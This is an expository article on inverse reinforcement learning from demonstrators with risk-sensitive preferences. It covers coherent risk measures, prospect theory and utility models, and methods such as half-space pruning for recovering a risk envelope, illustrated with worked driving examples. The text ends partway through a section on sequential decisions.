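# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrators with risk-sensitive preferences

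## What changes when a demonstrator is not risk-neutral?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives events numerical scores, and computes behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with recorded behaviour, often a person's, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers call the observed agent the demonstrator or the expert. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and they had in mind both teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

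Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is risk-neutral, meaning that they rank options by average reward alone, but people often care about more than the average. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates this with two lotteries, one paying 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, the other paying 50 for sure. Both average 50, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent, but most people take the sure 50. A risk-averse person gives up some average reward for a narrower spread of outcomes, and a risk-seeking person gives up some for a wider spread. Risk-sensitive IRL allows for such attitudes and tries to infer the demonstrator's, sometimes together with the reward.

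### The standard problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. It also has a starting distribution, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the discounted total of reward along the path that the agent ends up following:

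$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

In a random environment, the return $G$ is random too. Standard reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest mean return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$. The quantity $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, so in every state an optimal policy picks an action with the highest $Q^*$.

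For example, a driver chooses between two roads, where costs are negative rewards. The detour always costs 10. The direct road costs 0 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the driver crashes, which costs 60. The direct road's expected cost is $0.1 \times 60 = 6$, which is less than 10, so a risk-neutral driver takes it.

In IRL, the learner observes the driver's choices but not the costs. To infer the costs, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how reward determines action. Even then, the answer is rarely unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most algorithms use one of three behavioural models. The simplest is exact optimality, under which the risk-neutral driver always takes the direct route.

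People slip, so many methods use a Boltzmann policy, a noisy choice rule in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. With $\beta = 1$ the driver goes direct about 98% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.25$ about 73%. No positive $\beta$ makes the detour more likely than the direct road, so noise can explain an occasional detour but not a driver who usually takes it.

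The remaining standard model is maximum causal entropy. The agent maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping its action choices random, which again gives a softmax rule over a modified $Q$. Skalse and Abate defend the model with an example in which a passenger chooses between a direct train and a route with several connections that is slightly faster if she catches them all. A passenger who knows she makes mistakes may prefer the direct train. Her caution resembles risk aversion but concerns her own errors. The model still takes a plain average over random outcomes in the environment, such as the crash.

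An earlier maximum-entropy model shows how easily a risk attitude can enter unnoticed. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Where transitions are random, they multiplied this by the transition probabilities, an approximation they justified by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Randomness had no effect in their own application, because they modelled the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a road network with over 300,000 segments and treated every turn as deterministic.

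Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, analyses the case where the randomness does matter. The value of an action becomes the logarithm of an expected exponential, which is dominated by the best possible outcome. For the direct road, with no other adjustment, that value is $\log(0.9 + 0.1e^{-60}) \approx -0.105$. This is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.1 instead of 6, and raising the penalty for a crash from 60 to 6,000 has almost no effect on it. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking and repairs the model with a variational derivation that restores the ordinary expectation over next states.

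### The same two roads with a risk-averse driver

Now suppose the driver pays attention to bad cases. Conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the worst half of the direct road's cases consists of the crashes, with probability 0.1, and enough uneventful trips to make up the other 0.4:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.5} = \frac{0.1 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 0}{0.5} = 12.$$

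The detour costs 10 in every case, so its CVaR is 10 at any level. The direct road's CVaR is $6/\alpha$ for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, so a driver who minimises CVaR takes the detour when $\alpha$ is below 0.6. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the direct road's CVaR is 12, and the driver takes the detour. At $\alpha = 1$ the direct road's CVaR equals its expected cost of 6, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ or below it is 60, the cost of the crash itself.

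The calculation uses Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's definition of CVaR as an average of quantiles. A common shorter formula takes the mean cost, given that the cost is at or above the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) states it only for continuous distributions, and the direct road's costs are not continuous. Their median is 0, which is also the lowest possible cost, so the shorter formula would include every trip in the tail and give 6.

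### What the driver wants, believes and fears

An observer who sees only the detour cannot tell why the driver took it. Her choice depends on what she wants (the cost she puts on each outcome), what she believes (the probability she gives each outcome), and her risk attitude (how she ranks distributions of costs). Any one of these can account for the detour. A risk-neutral driver takes it if a crash costs her more than 100. A risk-neutral driver for whom a crash costs 60 takes it if she puts the chance of crashing above one in six. A driver with the costs and probabilities in the example takes it if she minimises CVaR at any level below 0.6.

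Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator believes the true transition probabilities and is risk-neutral, so the reward has to explain everything else about the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, object that a reward inferred this way mixes up the task with the demonstrator's attitude to risk. They want to represent the two separately, because knowing the risk attitude makes it easier to predict the demonstrator's choices in new situations. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong account of the demonstrator's motives is acceptable to someone who only wants to imitate behaviour, provided it helps the imitation, but not to someone who wants to know the person's preferences.

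A model of the demonstrator also needs to represent beliefs separately from risk preferences, since uncertainty about a hazard and aversion to it can produce the same behavior. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates the two in an experiment where a simulated agent drives to a target by either a short route through hazard cells or a longer safe one. The short route is better on average but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, and the agent must plan from a fixed dataset that may contain few observations of the hazard. Two of the agents compared use the same CVaR objective, so the difference in their driving comes from how they represent uncertainty. The one that plans with a single best estimate of the hazard drives unsafely while observations are scarce. The one that plans with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions compatible with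 the data, stays safe throughout.

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, also relax the assumption that the demonstrator knows the probabilities of disturbances. Their demonstrator still knows how the system moves and which disturbances can occur.

IRL can relax its assumptions about the demonstrator only so far. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a policy cannot be uniquely split into a reward function and a planning algorithm, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Observing the agent in more environments does not solve this, and neither does preferring simple explanations, so some assumption has to come from outside the data. Risk-sensitive IRL makes such an assumption by restricting the demonstrator to a family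 of risk attitudes with a definite mathematical form, and the choice of family determines what the method can find.

### Three families of model

**Coherent risk measures.** A risk measure $\rho$ turns a random cost $Z$ into a single number, and the agent picks the option with the lowest number. It is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ in every case, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$.
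- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$, so a toll of 5 on a road adds exactly 5 to its risk.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$, so doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$, which favours diversification.

On a finite set of outcomes every such measure has the form

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z],$$

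the worst expected cost over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions, which the literature calls the risk envelope. CVaR belongs to this family. At level 0.5 the worst distribution in its envelope doubles the crash probability to 0.2, and $0.2 \times 60$ is again 12. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the true distribution the agent is risk-neutral, and if it contains every distribution the agent looks only at the worst case, so the family covers everything from indifference to extreme caution.

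The axioms also restrict the driver's preferences. Translation invariance means that adding the same cost to both roads cannot affect her choice, and homogeneity means that the scale of the stakes cannot either. If the envelope includes the true probabilities, $\rho(Z)$ is never below the expected cost, so she cannot be risk-seeking. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think coherent risk measures are too narrow for real preferences, which may involve quantiles or the dispersion of outcomes. They use distortion riskmetrics, a broader class that reweights the quantiles of the cost. This class can describe a driver who judges a road by its 80th-percentile cost, although her preferences are not coherent. That percentile is 0 on the direct road, so she takes it however bad a crash would be.

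**Prospect-theoretic value functions.** Prospect theory is the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people actually choose under risk. Its value function scores outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point $y_0$. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual form as

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+ (y - y_0)^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > y_0,\\ -k_- (y_0 - y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le y_0. \end{cases}$$

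The weights $k_+$ and $k_-$ set how much gains and losses count, and $k_- > k_+$ gives loss aversion. The exponents set the curvature. Exponents below 1 make the agent risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, as people typically are in experiments on one-off decisions. Exponents above 1 reverse this pattern. Ratliff and Mazumdar describe exponents of exactly 1 as risk-neutral, but this is true only when the two weights are equal, because unequal weights leave a kink at the reference point.

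The driver's choice of route can depend on her reference point. Suppose the exponents are 1 and losses count double. If her reference is a free trip, both roads are losses. The detour scores $-20$ and the direct road averages $-12$, so she goes direct. If her reference is the detour she normally takes, the detour scores 0. The direct road is now a gain of 10 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 50 with probability 0.1, for an average score of $9 - 10 = -1$, so she takes the detour. A coherent risk measure cannot produce this reversal, because moving the reference point adds the same constant to both roads' scores.

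Inside an MDP, Ratliff and Mazumdar assign an uncertain outcome $Y$ the value $z$ that solves $\mathbb{E}[v(Y - z)] = v_0$, where $v_0$ is a fixed acceptance level, rather than averaging $v$ over outcomes. Gains and losses are therefore relative to the agent's own prediction. With $v_0$ and the reference point at 0 and losses again counting double, the direct road is equivalent to a certain loss of about 10.9, so the driver takes the detour. Shen, Tobia and colleagues had already shown in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that applying a utility to prediction errors in effect distorts the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. This matters because prospect theory also includes a systematic misweighting of probabilities, which $v$ alone leaves out.

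**Utility over return.** Here the agent applies an increasing function $U$ to the total reward of an episode and maximises the expectation of the result:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[ U\!\left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h) \right) \right].$$

A concave $U$ makes the agent risk-averse, a convex one risk-seeking, and a linear one risk-neutral. For a single decision with a fixed reference point, the value function $v$ above is one possible $U$. The two families differ over several steps because $U$ applies once, to the total, while Ratliff and Mazumdar's $v$ applies at every step.

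The best-known case is exponential utility. Its certainty equivalent, the certain cost that the agent finds as good as the gamble, is $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z}]$ for a cost $Z$ and a risk-aversion parameter $\lambda > 0$. For the direct road this is about 7.9 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 10.4 at $\lambda = 0.02$, so the driver switches to the detour at some $\lambda$ between these values. Textbooks often approximate the formula by the mean plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. This is accurate for small $\lambda$ but can fail when there is a rare large loss. At $\lambda = 0.02$ it gives 9.2 for the direct road and wrongly predicts that the driver takes it.

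With most other utilities, the agent's past earnings affect its next choice. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble after collecting €1,000, but the sure money after collecting nothing. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot produce both choices. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard remedy for planning, which is to use an ordinary MDP with an enlarged state. In Lazzati and Metelli's version, the state also includes the reward collected so far. They also prove that if the environment is deterministic, $U$ makes no difference to the optimal behaviour. Demonstrations like those on the taxi network, where every turn is certain, would therefore contain no information about the drivers' utility.

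### Where the models came from

Risk-sensitive control also began with exponential utility. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) showed how to maximise the certainty equivalent of the reward from a Markov process for a decision-maker with constant risk sensitivity. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, the paper gave the field its name, and many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean only the exponential case.

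The other models draw more on experiments on human choice. Singh and colleagues cite Maurice Allais's lottery choices of 1953 among the evidence that expected utility describes people badly even when they know the probabilities. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, and this can be tested. Suppose the driver must choose a road now, and a fair coin will then decide whether the trip takes place at all. An expected-utility driver who preferred the detour before still prefers it, since the coin only halves the difference between the roads. A driver who minimises CVaR at level 0.5 switches from the detour to the direct road, because the detour now has a CVaR of 10 and the direct road one of 6. (If the coin then sends her on the trip and she may choose again, she goes back to the detour.) Allais's subjects showed departures from linearity of this general kind, and no choice of $U$ reproduces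 them.

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment on unknown probabilities, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People overwhelmingly prefer the first urn when offered $10 for drawing red, and also when offered $10 for drawing black. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, whatever the utility of $10, because the first choice suggests a belief that it holds fewer than 50 red balls and the second a belief that it holds more. A set of beliefs can explain both. If a person allows for anything from 30 to 70 red balls and judges each bet by its worst case, the second urn is worth $3 on either colour, against $5 for the first. Majumdar and colleagues chose coherent risk measures partly because the risk envelope can represent uncertainty about the probabilities as well as dislike of risk.

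Their 2017 paper was, to their knowledge, the first to build risk sensitivity into IRL under general axioms of this kind. Earlier work in neuroeconomics had fitted narrower models to people's choices. Shen and colleagues, for instance, found that a risk-sensitive learning rule fitted their subjects' behaviour significantly better. Prospect-theoretic work began the same year as the IRL paper, with *Gradient-based inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2017) and the longer paper by Ratliff and Mazumdar. The methods differ in what they take as given. Majumdar and colleagues treat both known and unknown cost functions. Ratliff and Mazumdar build the rewards in their ride-sharing example from a company's price and travel-time data and fit the value function to behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli also take the reward as given and infer only $U$, though they call learning both at once the most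 interesting and hardest version of the problem.

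## How can a coherent risk measure be recovered from actions?

A coherent risk measure is the worst-case expected cost over a set of probability distributions, called its risk envelope. Finding a demonstrator's envelope is therefore enough to learn how they rank uncertain costs. Majumdar and colleagues, and then Singh and colleagues in a longer version of the same work, start from all possible distributions and use each observed action to rule out some that cannot belong to the envelope. The method works best for single decisions with known costs. It needs approximations when the costs are unknown or the demonstrator makes several decisions in a row.

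### What the axioms allow and exclude

The representation theorem goes back to Philippe Artzner and three colleagues in 1999. On a finite set of outcomes, a risk measure satisfies the four axioms if and only if it equals the worst expected cost over some closed, convex envelope $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions. It is easy to check that any such worst-case expectation satisfies the axioms. If one cost is lower than another in every outcome, its expectation is lower under every distribution. Adding 5 to every cost adds 5 to every expectation, and therefore to the largest one. Doubling every cost doubles the largest expectation. The worst case for the sum of two costs cannot exceed the sum of their separate worst cases, because the same distribution must apply to both costs. The converse is harder to prove, but the inference depends on it. It guarantees that any coherent measure the demonstrator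 uses has an envelope, so the learner can look for that envelope without first assuming that the measure is CVaR or any other particular one.

Both papers also assume that the envelope is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Expected cost is linear in the probabilities, so some corner always gives the worst case. With two outcomes, the envelope is an interval. For example, a driver who minimises CVaR at level 0.5 judges the direct road as if the chance of a crash could be anything from 0 to 0.2. With three outcomes, the envelope is a polygon inside a triangle.

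Positive homogeneity excludes risk attitudes that vary with the size of the stakes, such as that of a driver with exponential utility and $\lambda = 0.01$. She takes the direct road because its certainty equivalent of 7.9 is below the detour's cost of 10. If every cost doubles, the detour costs 20 but the direct road's certainty equivalent rises to 20.9, so she switches to the detour.

Value at risk, a quantile of the cost, is not subadditive. Suppose a driver judges her day by its 85th-percentile cost. One trip on the direct road has a value at risk of 0 because nine in ten trips end safely. Two independent trips both end safely with probability only 0.81, so their combined value at risk is 60. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) lists the exponential measure and value at risk among the standard risk measures that are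 not coherent.

Singh and colleagues defend coherent risk measures partly by pointing to a weakness of exponential utility. They cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that if expected-utility maximisers are even slightly averse to moderate risks, they must be implausibly averse to large ones. This is a good argument against using expected utility to explain caution about small stakes, but it does not show that people's risk attitudes are independent of the stakes, as positive homogeneity requires.

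### One decision with known costs

In the simplest case the demonstrator is in a known state $x$ and chooses a control $u$, such as a speed, from a bounded range. One of $L$ disturbances then occurs. If $g_j(x,u)$ is the cost when disturbance $j$ occurs, the demonstrator solves

$$\min_u \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{L} q_j\, g_j(x,u).$$

The learner knows the costs $g_j$ and observes the state $x^*$ and the chosen control $u^*$, but does not know the envelope or how many corners it has.

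Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the conditions that an optimal choice has to meet. If $u^*$ is optimal, the envelope must contain a distribution $\bar v$ that is a worst case for $u^*$ and under which a small change in the control would not reduce the expected cost. (Several corners may tie for worst, in which case $\bar v$ can be a mixture of them.) For every component of the control that is not at its limit, this means that the slope of the expected cost is zero:

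$$\sum_{j} \bar v_j \, \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial u}(x^*,u^*) = 0.$$

For a component at its limit, the slope only has to be one that would push it further outwards. All these conditions are linear in the probabilities, so the learner can search the distributions that meet them with a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The learner uses it to find $\tau'$, the highest expected cost that any of these distributions gives to the observed action.

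The demonstrator's own $\bar v$ is one of the candidates, so $\tau'$ is at least as large as the risk that the demonstrator actually assigned to $u^*$. By definition, no distribution in the envelope gives $u^*$ an expected cost above that risk. Every $q$ in the envelope must therefore satisfy

$$\sum_j q_j\, g_j(x^*,u^*) \le \tau'.$$

This inequality describes a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The learner discards everything on the other side and repeats the calculation with the next demonstration. The remaining region is an outer bound, which must contain the envelope if the model is right.

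A small example shows how much one action can reveal. A driver chooses a speed $u$ between 0 and 1 on a road that may be icy. Her cost is $100(1-u)^2$ in lost time if the road is dry and $100u^2$ in danger if it is icy. Her envelope contains every probability of ice from 0.1 to 0.3. At speeds above 0.5, her cost is higher on ice, so her worst case is an ice probability of 0.3. She therefore minimises $70(1-u)^2 + 30u^2$ by driving at 0.7.

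The learner sees only the demonstrator's speed, 0.7. At that speed, the slope of the expected cost is zero only if the probability of ice is 0.3. The costs are 9 on a dry road and 49 on an icy one, so $\tau' = 0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 49 = 21$. The half-space is $9(1-q) + 49q \le 21$, which simplifies to $q \le 0.3$, so the learner can find the exact upper end of the demonstrator's envelope from a single trip.

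With more outcomes, many distributions may satisfy the slope conditions. The linear program then picks the one with the highest expected cost, which makes the cut looser than it could be. The learner can tighten the cut by searching only the distributions that earlier cuts have not ruled out, since the demonstrator's $\bar v$ must be among them.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated linear system with ten state variables, five controls and three possible disturbances. The cost was quadratic, the matrices were random, and the true envelope was a random polygon. After about 20 sampled states, the outer bound nearly matched the envelope. The error in predicted actions, measured on 30 separate demonstrations, had dropped sharply after only ten. These conditions were favourable because five controls give five slope equations, while a distribution over three disturbances has only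 two free numbers. Each demonstration therefore usually determines $\bar v$ completely. In a problem with many disturbances and one or two controls, the cuts would be looser.

Choices from a short list reveal much less. If the driver from the earlier example takes the detour, the learner finds out only that her envelope includes some crash probability of at least one in six. This rules out some small envelopes but removes nothing from the outer bound. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) draws a similar contrast for optimisation problems in general. In a smooth quadratic problem, an observed decision can fix the preference parameters exactly, but in a linear program, a decision at a corner is compatible with a cone of objectives. Decisions in further environments can only shrink the set of compatible preferences, because the true preferences must lie in the compatible set from every environment.

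The cuts are also valid only if every action is exactly optimal. Suppose the driver on the icy road is distracted once and drives at 0.9. The same calculation then gives $q \le 0.1$, and later careful trips cannot raise that limit. The learner would therefore underestimate her caution. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error in the opposite direction. If a demonstrator changed from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through, their algorithm would still return a risk-averse envelope, because it cannot restore what it has pruned.

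### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Singh and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the learner predicts the demonstrator's action correctly in every state of a given region. The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The demonstrations are all optimal, and there are infinitely many of them, with states arbitrarily close to every point of a closed, bounded and convex region.
- The cost under each disturbance is strictly convex in the control and varies continuously with the state.
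- The controls that keep this cost below any given value form a bounded set.

The proof first shows that the current outer bound reproduces the latest demonstration. The linear program's solution $\bar v$ is a worst case for $u^*$ within the new bound, and $u^*$ is the best reply to $\bar v$. A demonstrator whose envelope was the whole outer bound would therefore also have chosen $u^*$. This step needs the tighter version of the linear program, which is restricted to the current bound.

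As demonstrations accumulate, the bounds shrink towards a limiting set. The demonstrated states come arbitrarily close to every state in the region, and the best action changes continuously with both the state and the envelope, so predictions that are right at the demonstrated states must be right throughout the region. This continuity argument needs a single best action in each state, which strict convexity guarantees. The paper leaves convergence for non-convex costs as an open problem, although the outer bound still contains the true envelope in that case.

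The theorem allows the limiting set to be larger than the envelope. On the icy road, the learner cannot find the lower end of the driver's interval from more trips at the same costs, because her worst case is always the upper end. Trips of different lengths do not help either, because they multiply both costs by the same factor. The learner ends up with the interval from 0 to 0.3 instead of 0.1 to 0.3, but still predicts her speed perfectly.

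The difference matters when the learner has to predict a different kind of choice. Suppose someone offers her a bet that costs 5 and pays 100 if the road is icy. Her worst case is now the lowest probability of ice in her envelope, 0.1, where the bet gains 5 on average, so she accepts. The learner's interval goes down to 0, where the bet loses 5, so the learner wrongly predicts that she refuses.

*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) relates its work to an existing distinction between these two goals. An estimator can be consistent in that its predicted decisions become as good as possible, or in that its parameters approach the true ones. Only the second requires the behaviour to identify the parameters. Singh and colleagues' theorem shows the first kind of consistency, which is enough to imitate the driver on the same road. In their simulated linear system, they also closely recovered the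 envelope itself, presumably because random states changed which disturbances were costly.

### Allowing the stakes to matter

A year before the first of these papers, operations research already had a method for a wider family of risk attitudes. Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, drops positive homogeneity and keeps monotonicity and convexity, the requirement that diversifying should not increase risk. In the version closest to coherent risk, Li also keeps translation invariance. A measure of this kind has the form

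$$\rho(Z) = \sup_q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_q[Z] - \kappa(q) \right\},$$

where $\kappa(q)$ is a penalty that makes some distributions count for less than others. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the envelope and infinite outside it.

The penalty lets the demonstrator's caution depend on the stakes. For the driver with exponential utility and $\lambda = 0.01$, the distribution that determines her risk on the direct road assigns a crash a probability of about 0.17 instead of 0.1. If every cost doubles, the penalty stays the same but a crash matters twice as much, so the probability rises to about 0.27. A single envelope cannot produce both probabilities for the same road.

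A richer family leaves more candidates that explain the same behaviour, so Li needs a rule for choosing among them. The researcher supplies a reference risk function $\tilde\rho$, such as a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. The method then finds the risk function closest to it under which all the observed decisions are optimal:

$$\min_{\rho} \; \lVert \rho - \tilde{\rho} \rVert_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_d^* \in \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}_d} \rho(Z(x)) \;\; \text{for every observed decision } d.$$

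The method can also use direct comparisons, in which the demonstrator says which of two random losses they prefer. There are infinitely many candidate functions, but Li shows that at least one best solution is determined by its values at a finite list of losses, namely those chosen or compared in the data and a few that describe the reference. For a broad class of references, the search then becomes a finite convex program. A computer can solve this program efficiently whenever it can efficiently solve the original decision problem with a weighted average in place of the risk function.

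Li's method and half-space pruning therefore fill gaps in the data differently. Pruning keeps every distribution it cannot rule out, so its predictions err towards caution. Li's estimate stays near the reference, so its quality in unobserved situations depends on the quality of the reference. Li argues that the estimate can converge to the true function as the demonstrator answers more comparisons, if the true function is convex.

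Li tested the method on a simulated investor whose true risk measure was exponential. The reference risk measure gave a weight of 0.2 to the average loss and 0.8 to the average of the worst 10% of losses. In an example with two assets and two equally likely outcomes, optimizing the reference alone put all the money in the less volatile asset. Li then gave the method the portfolios that the simulated investor would choose at various levels of risk aversion. The estimated risk function differed from the reference for small gains and losses, enough to make the observed portfolio optimal, and followed it more closely for large ones. Larger tests used 5,000 simulated problems with five assets each, and Li reports that the resulting portfolios performed well under both the investor's true measure and the reference. However, as in the first algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues, the learner knows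 the losses exactly and the investor makes no mistakes.

### When the costs are unknown as well

An observer of real behaviour rarely knows the demonstrator's costs. Singh and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and damage, with unknown weights $c_h$:

$$g_j(x,u) = \sum_h c_h\, \phi_{jh}(x,u),$$

where $\phi_{jh}$ is the value of feature $h$ if disturbance $j$ occurs. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no choice, because of positive homogeneity, so the learner can require them to be non-negative and sum to 1.

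The slope conditions now contain products of two unknowns, a probability $v_j$ and a weight $c_h$, so they are no longer linear. The authors replace each product with a new variable $z_{jh} = v_j c_h$. In these variables the conditions are linear again, and the learner can prune as before, with the extra requirement that the $z_{jh}$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The result is a polytope $\mathcal{Q}_z$ of matrices. The learner can predict actions from it directly by solving

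$$\min_u \max_{z \in \mathcal{Q}_z} \sum_{j,h} z_{jh}\, \phi_{jh}(x,u).$$

This does not determine which part of $z$ is probability and which part is cost. Separating them helps the learner predict what the same person would do in a task with different costs but the same risk attitude. It also reduces the computation needed for prediction, because $\mathcal{Q}_z$ can have very many corners.

The separation uses the fact that both the probabilities and the weights sum to 1. Adding up $z_{jh}$ over the disturbances gives the weight $c_h$, and adding it up over the features gives the probability $v_j$. Suppose the probabilities of a dry and an icy road are 0.7 and 0.3, and the weights on time and damage are 0.6 and 0.4. With a row for each outcome and a column for each feature, the matrix of products is

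$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.28 \\ 0.18 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rows sum to 0.7 and 0.3, and its columns to 0.6 and 0.4. The learner computes the row and column sums of every corner of $\mathcal{Q}_z$. Each corner gives an estimate of the weights and a distribution that should belong to the envelope.

The sums recover the right factors only if the matrix really is a product of one column of probabilities and one row of weights. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of each other. Rank one is not a linear condition, nor even a convex one, so the authors leave it out of the linear program. The learner may therefore end up with a matrix such as

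$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.20 \\ 0.10 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has exactly the same row and column sums. It describes someone who gives time five-sevenths of the weight on a dry road but only a third on an icy one. No fixed pair of weights fits this person, so the weights and probabilities that the sums produce would predict different behaviour from the matrix itself.

The authors suggest checking that all corners give nearly the same weights, since the demonstrator has only one set, and that each corner is close to a rank-one matrix. Agreement on the weights is not enough by itself, as the two matrices above show. Even if both checks succeed, the learner may have missed part of $\mathcal{Q}_z$, for the same reasons that it may miss part of the envelope when the costs are known.

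In a second test on the same kind of simulated system, Singh and colleagues used three random quadratic features with random weights. After 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones, and the estimated envelope closely fitted the true one. The first test, in which the costs were known, needed about 20 demonstrations, so learning the costs as well took roughly ten times as many in this example. The learner was also given the correct features, and the simulated demonstrator followed the model exactly. The test shows that the weights and the envelope can both be recovered when all the assumptions hold, but human demonstrators are unlikely to satisfy them all. It also remains harder to tell a cautious attitude from a mistaken belief, because an envelope can represent either.

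### Several decisions in a row

Most behaviour of interest in IRL involves more than one decision. Majumdar and colleagues suppose that a new disturbance arrives every $N$ time steps and lasts until the next one. They divide the time around each arrival into two phases. In the "prepare" phase, the demonstrator does not know which disturbance is coming and moves to a position from which they can cope with any of them. In the "react" phase, they know the disturbance and respond to it. For instance, a cautious driver behind an erratic car drops back just before its next manoeuvre and closes the gap afterwards.

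The 2017 paper assumes that the demonstrator looks ahead only as far as the next disturbance. The react phase then involves no uncertainty, so risk attitude does not affect it, and the learner can infer the costs from the react phases with standard IRL. The learner then uses these costs to calculate how the demonstrator would have reacted to disturbances that did not occur. For example, if the car ahead braked, the learner calculates how the demonstrator would have reacted if that car had accelerated instead. Once every branch is complete, a linear program yields a half-space as before. Each program took about a tenth of a second on a 2015 laptop.

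People who look further ahead need a rule for combining risks over time. Singh and colleagues nest one risk measure inside another:

$$\rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \rho_2(Z_3 + \cdots))\big).$$

$Z_t$ is the cost of stage $t$. At each stage the demonstrator applies the same envelope to the coming cost plus their own assessment of everything after it. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) distinguish this recursive approach from a static one, which applies a single risk measure to the total cost. They prefer the recursive approach because it is consistent over time. The driver who chose the direct road before a coin toss but the detour afterward was using a static measure, and a recursive one would have prevented the reversal.

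Nesting is a substantive assumption about the demonstrator because it can make her much more cautious over several trips. For two independent trips on the direct road and CVaR at level 0.1, a static driver looks at the worst tenth of all possible days. These are the 1% of days with two crashes and another 9% with one, so her risk is $(0.01 \times 120 + 0.09 \times 60)/0.1 = 66$. A nested driver treats a crash as certain on each trip, so her risk is 120. If a learner fits a nested model to someone who uses a static measure, it will need a smaller envelope to compensate.

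Looking several disturbances ahead also defeats the half-space method. Every reaction that the learner did not see now depends on further plans that it did not see either. The optimality conditions become non-linear in these unknowns, and the authors found the resulting problem intractable. They replace it with a statistical model that fixes the directions of the envelope's faces and learns how far in each face lies:

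$$\mathcal{Q}_r = \{ v : a_j^\top v \le b_j - r_j, \;\; j = 1, \dots, M \}.$$

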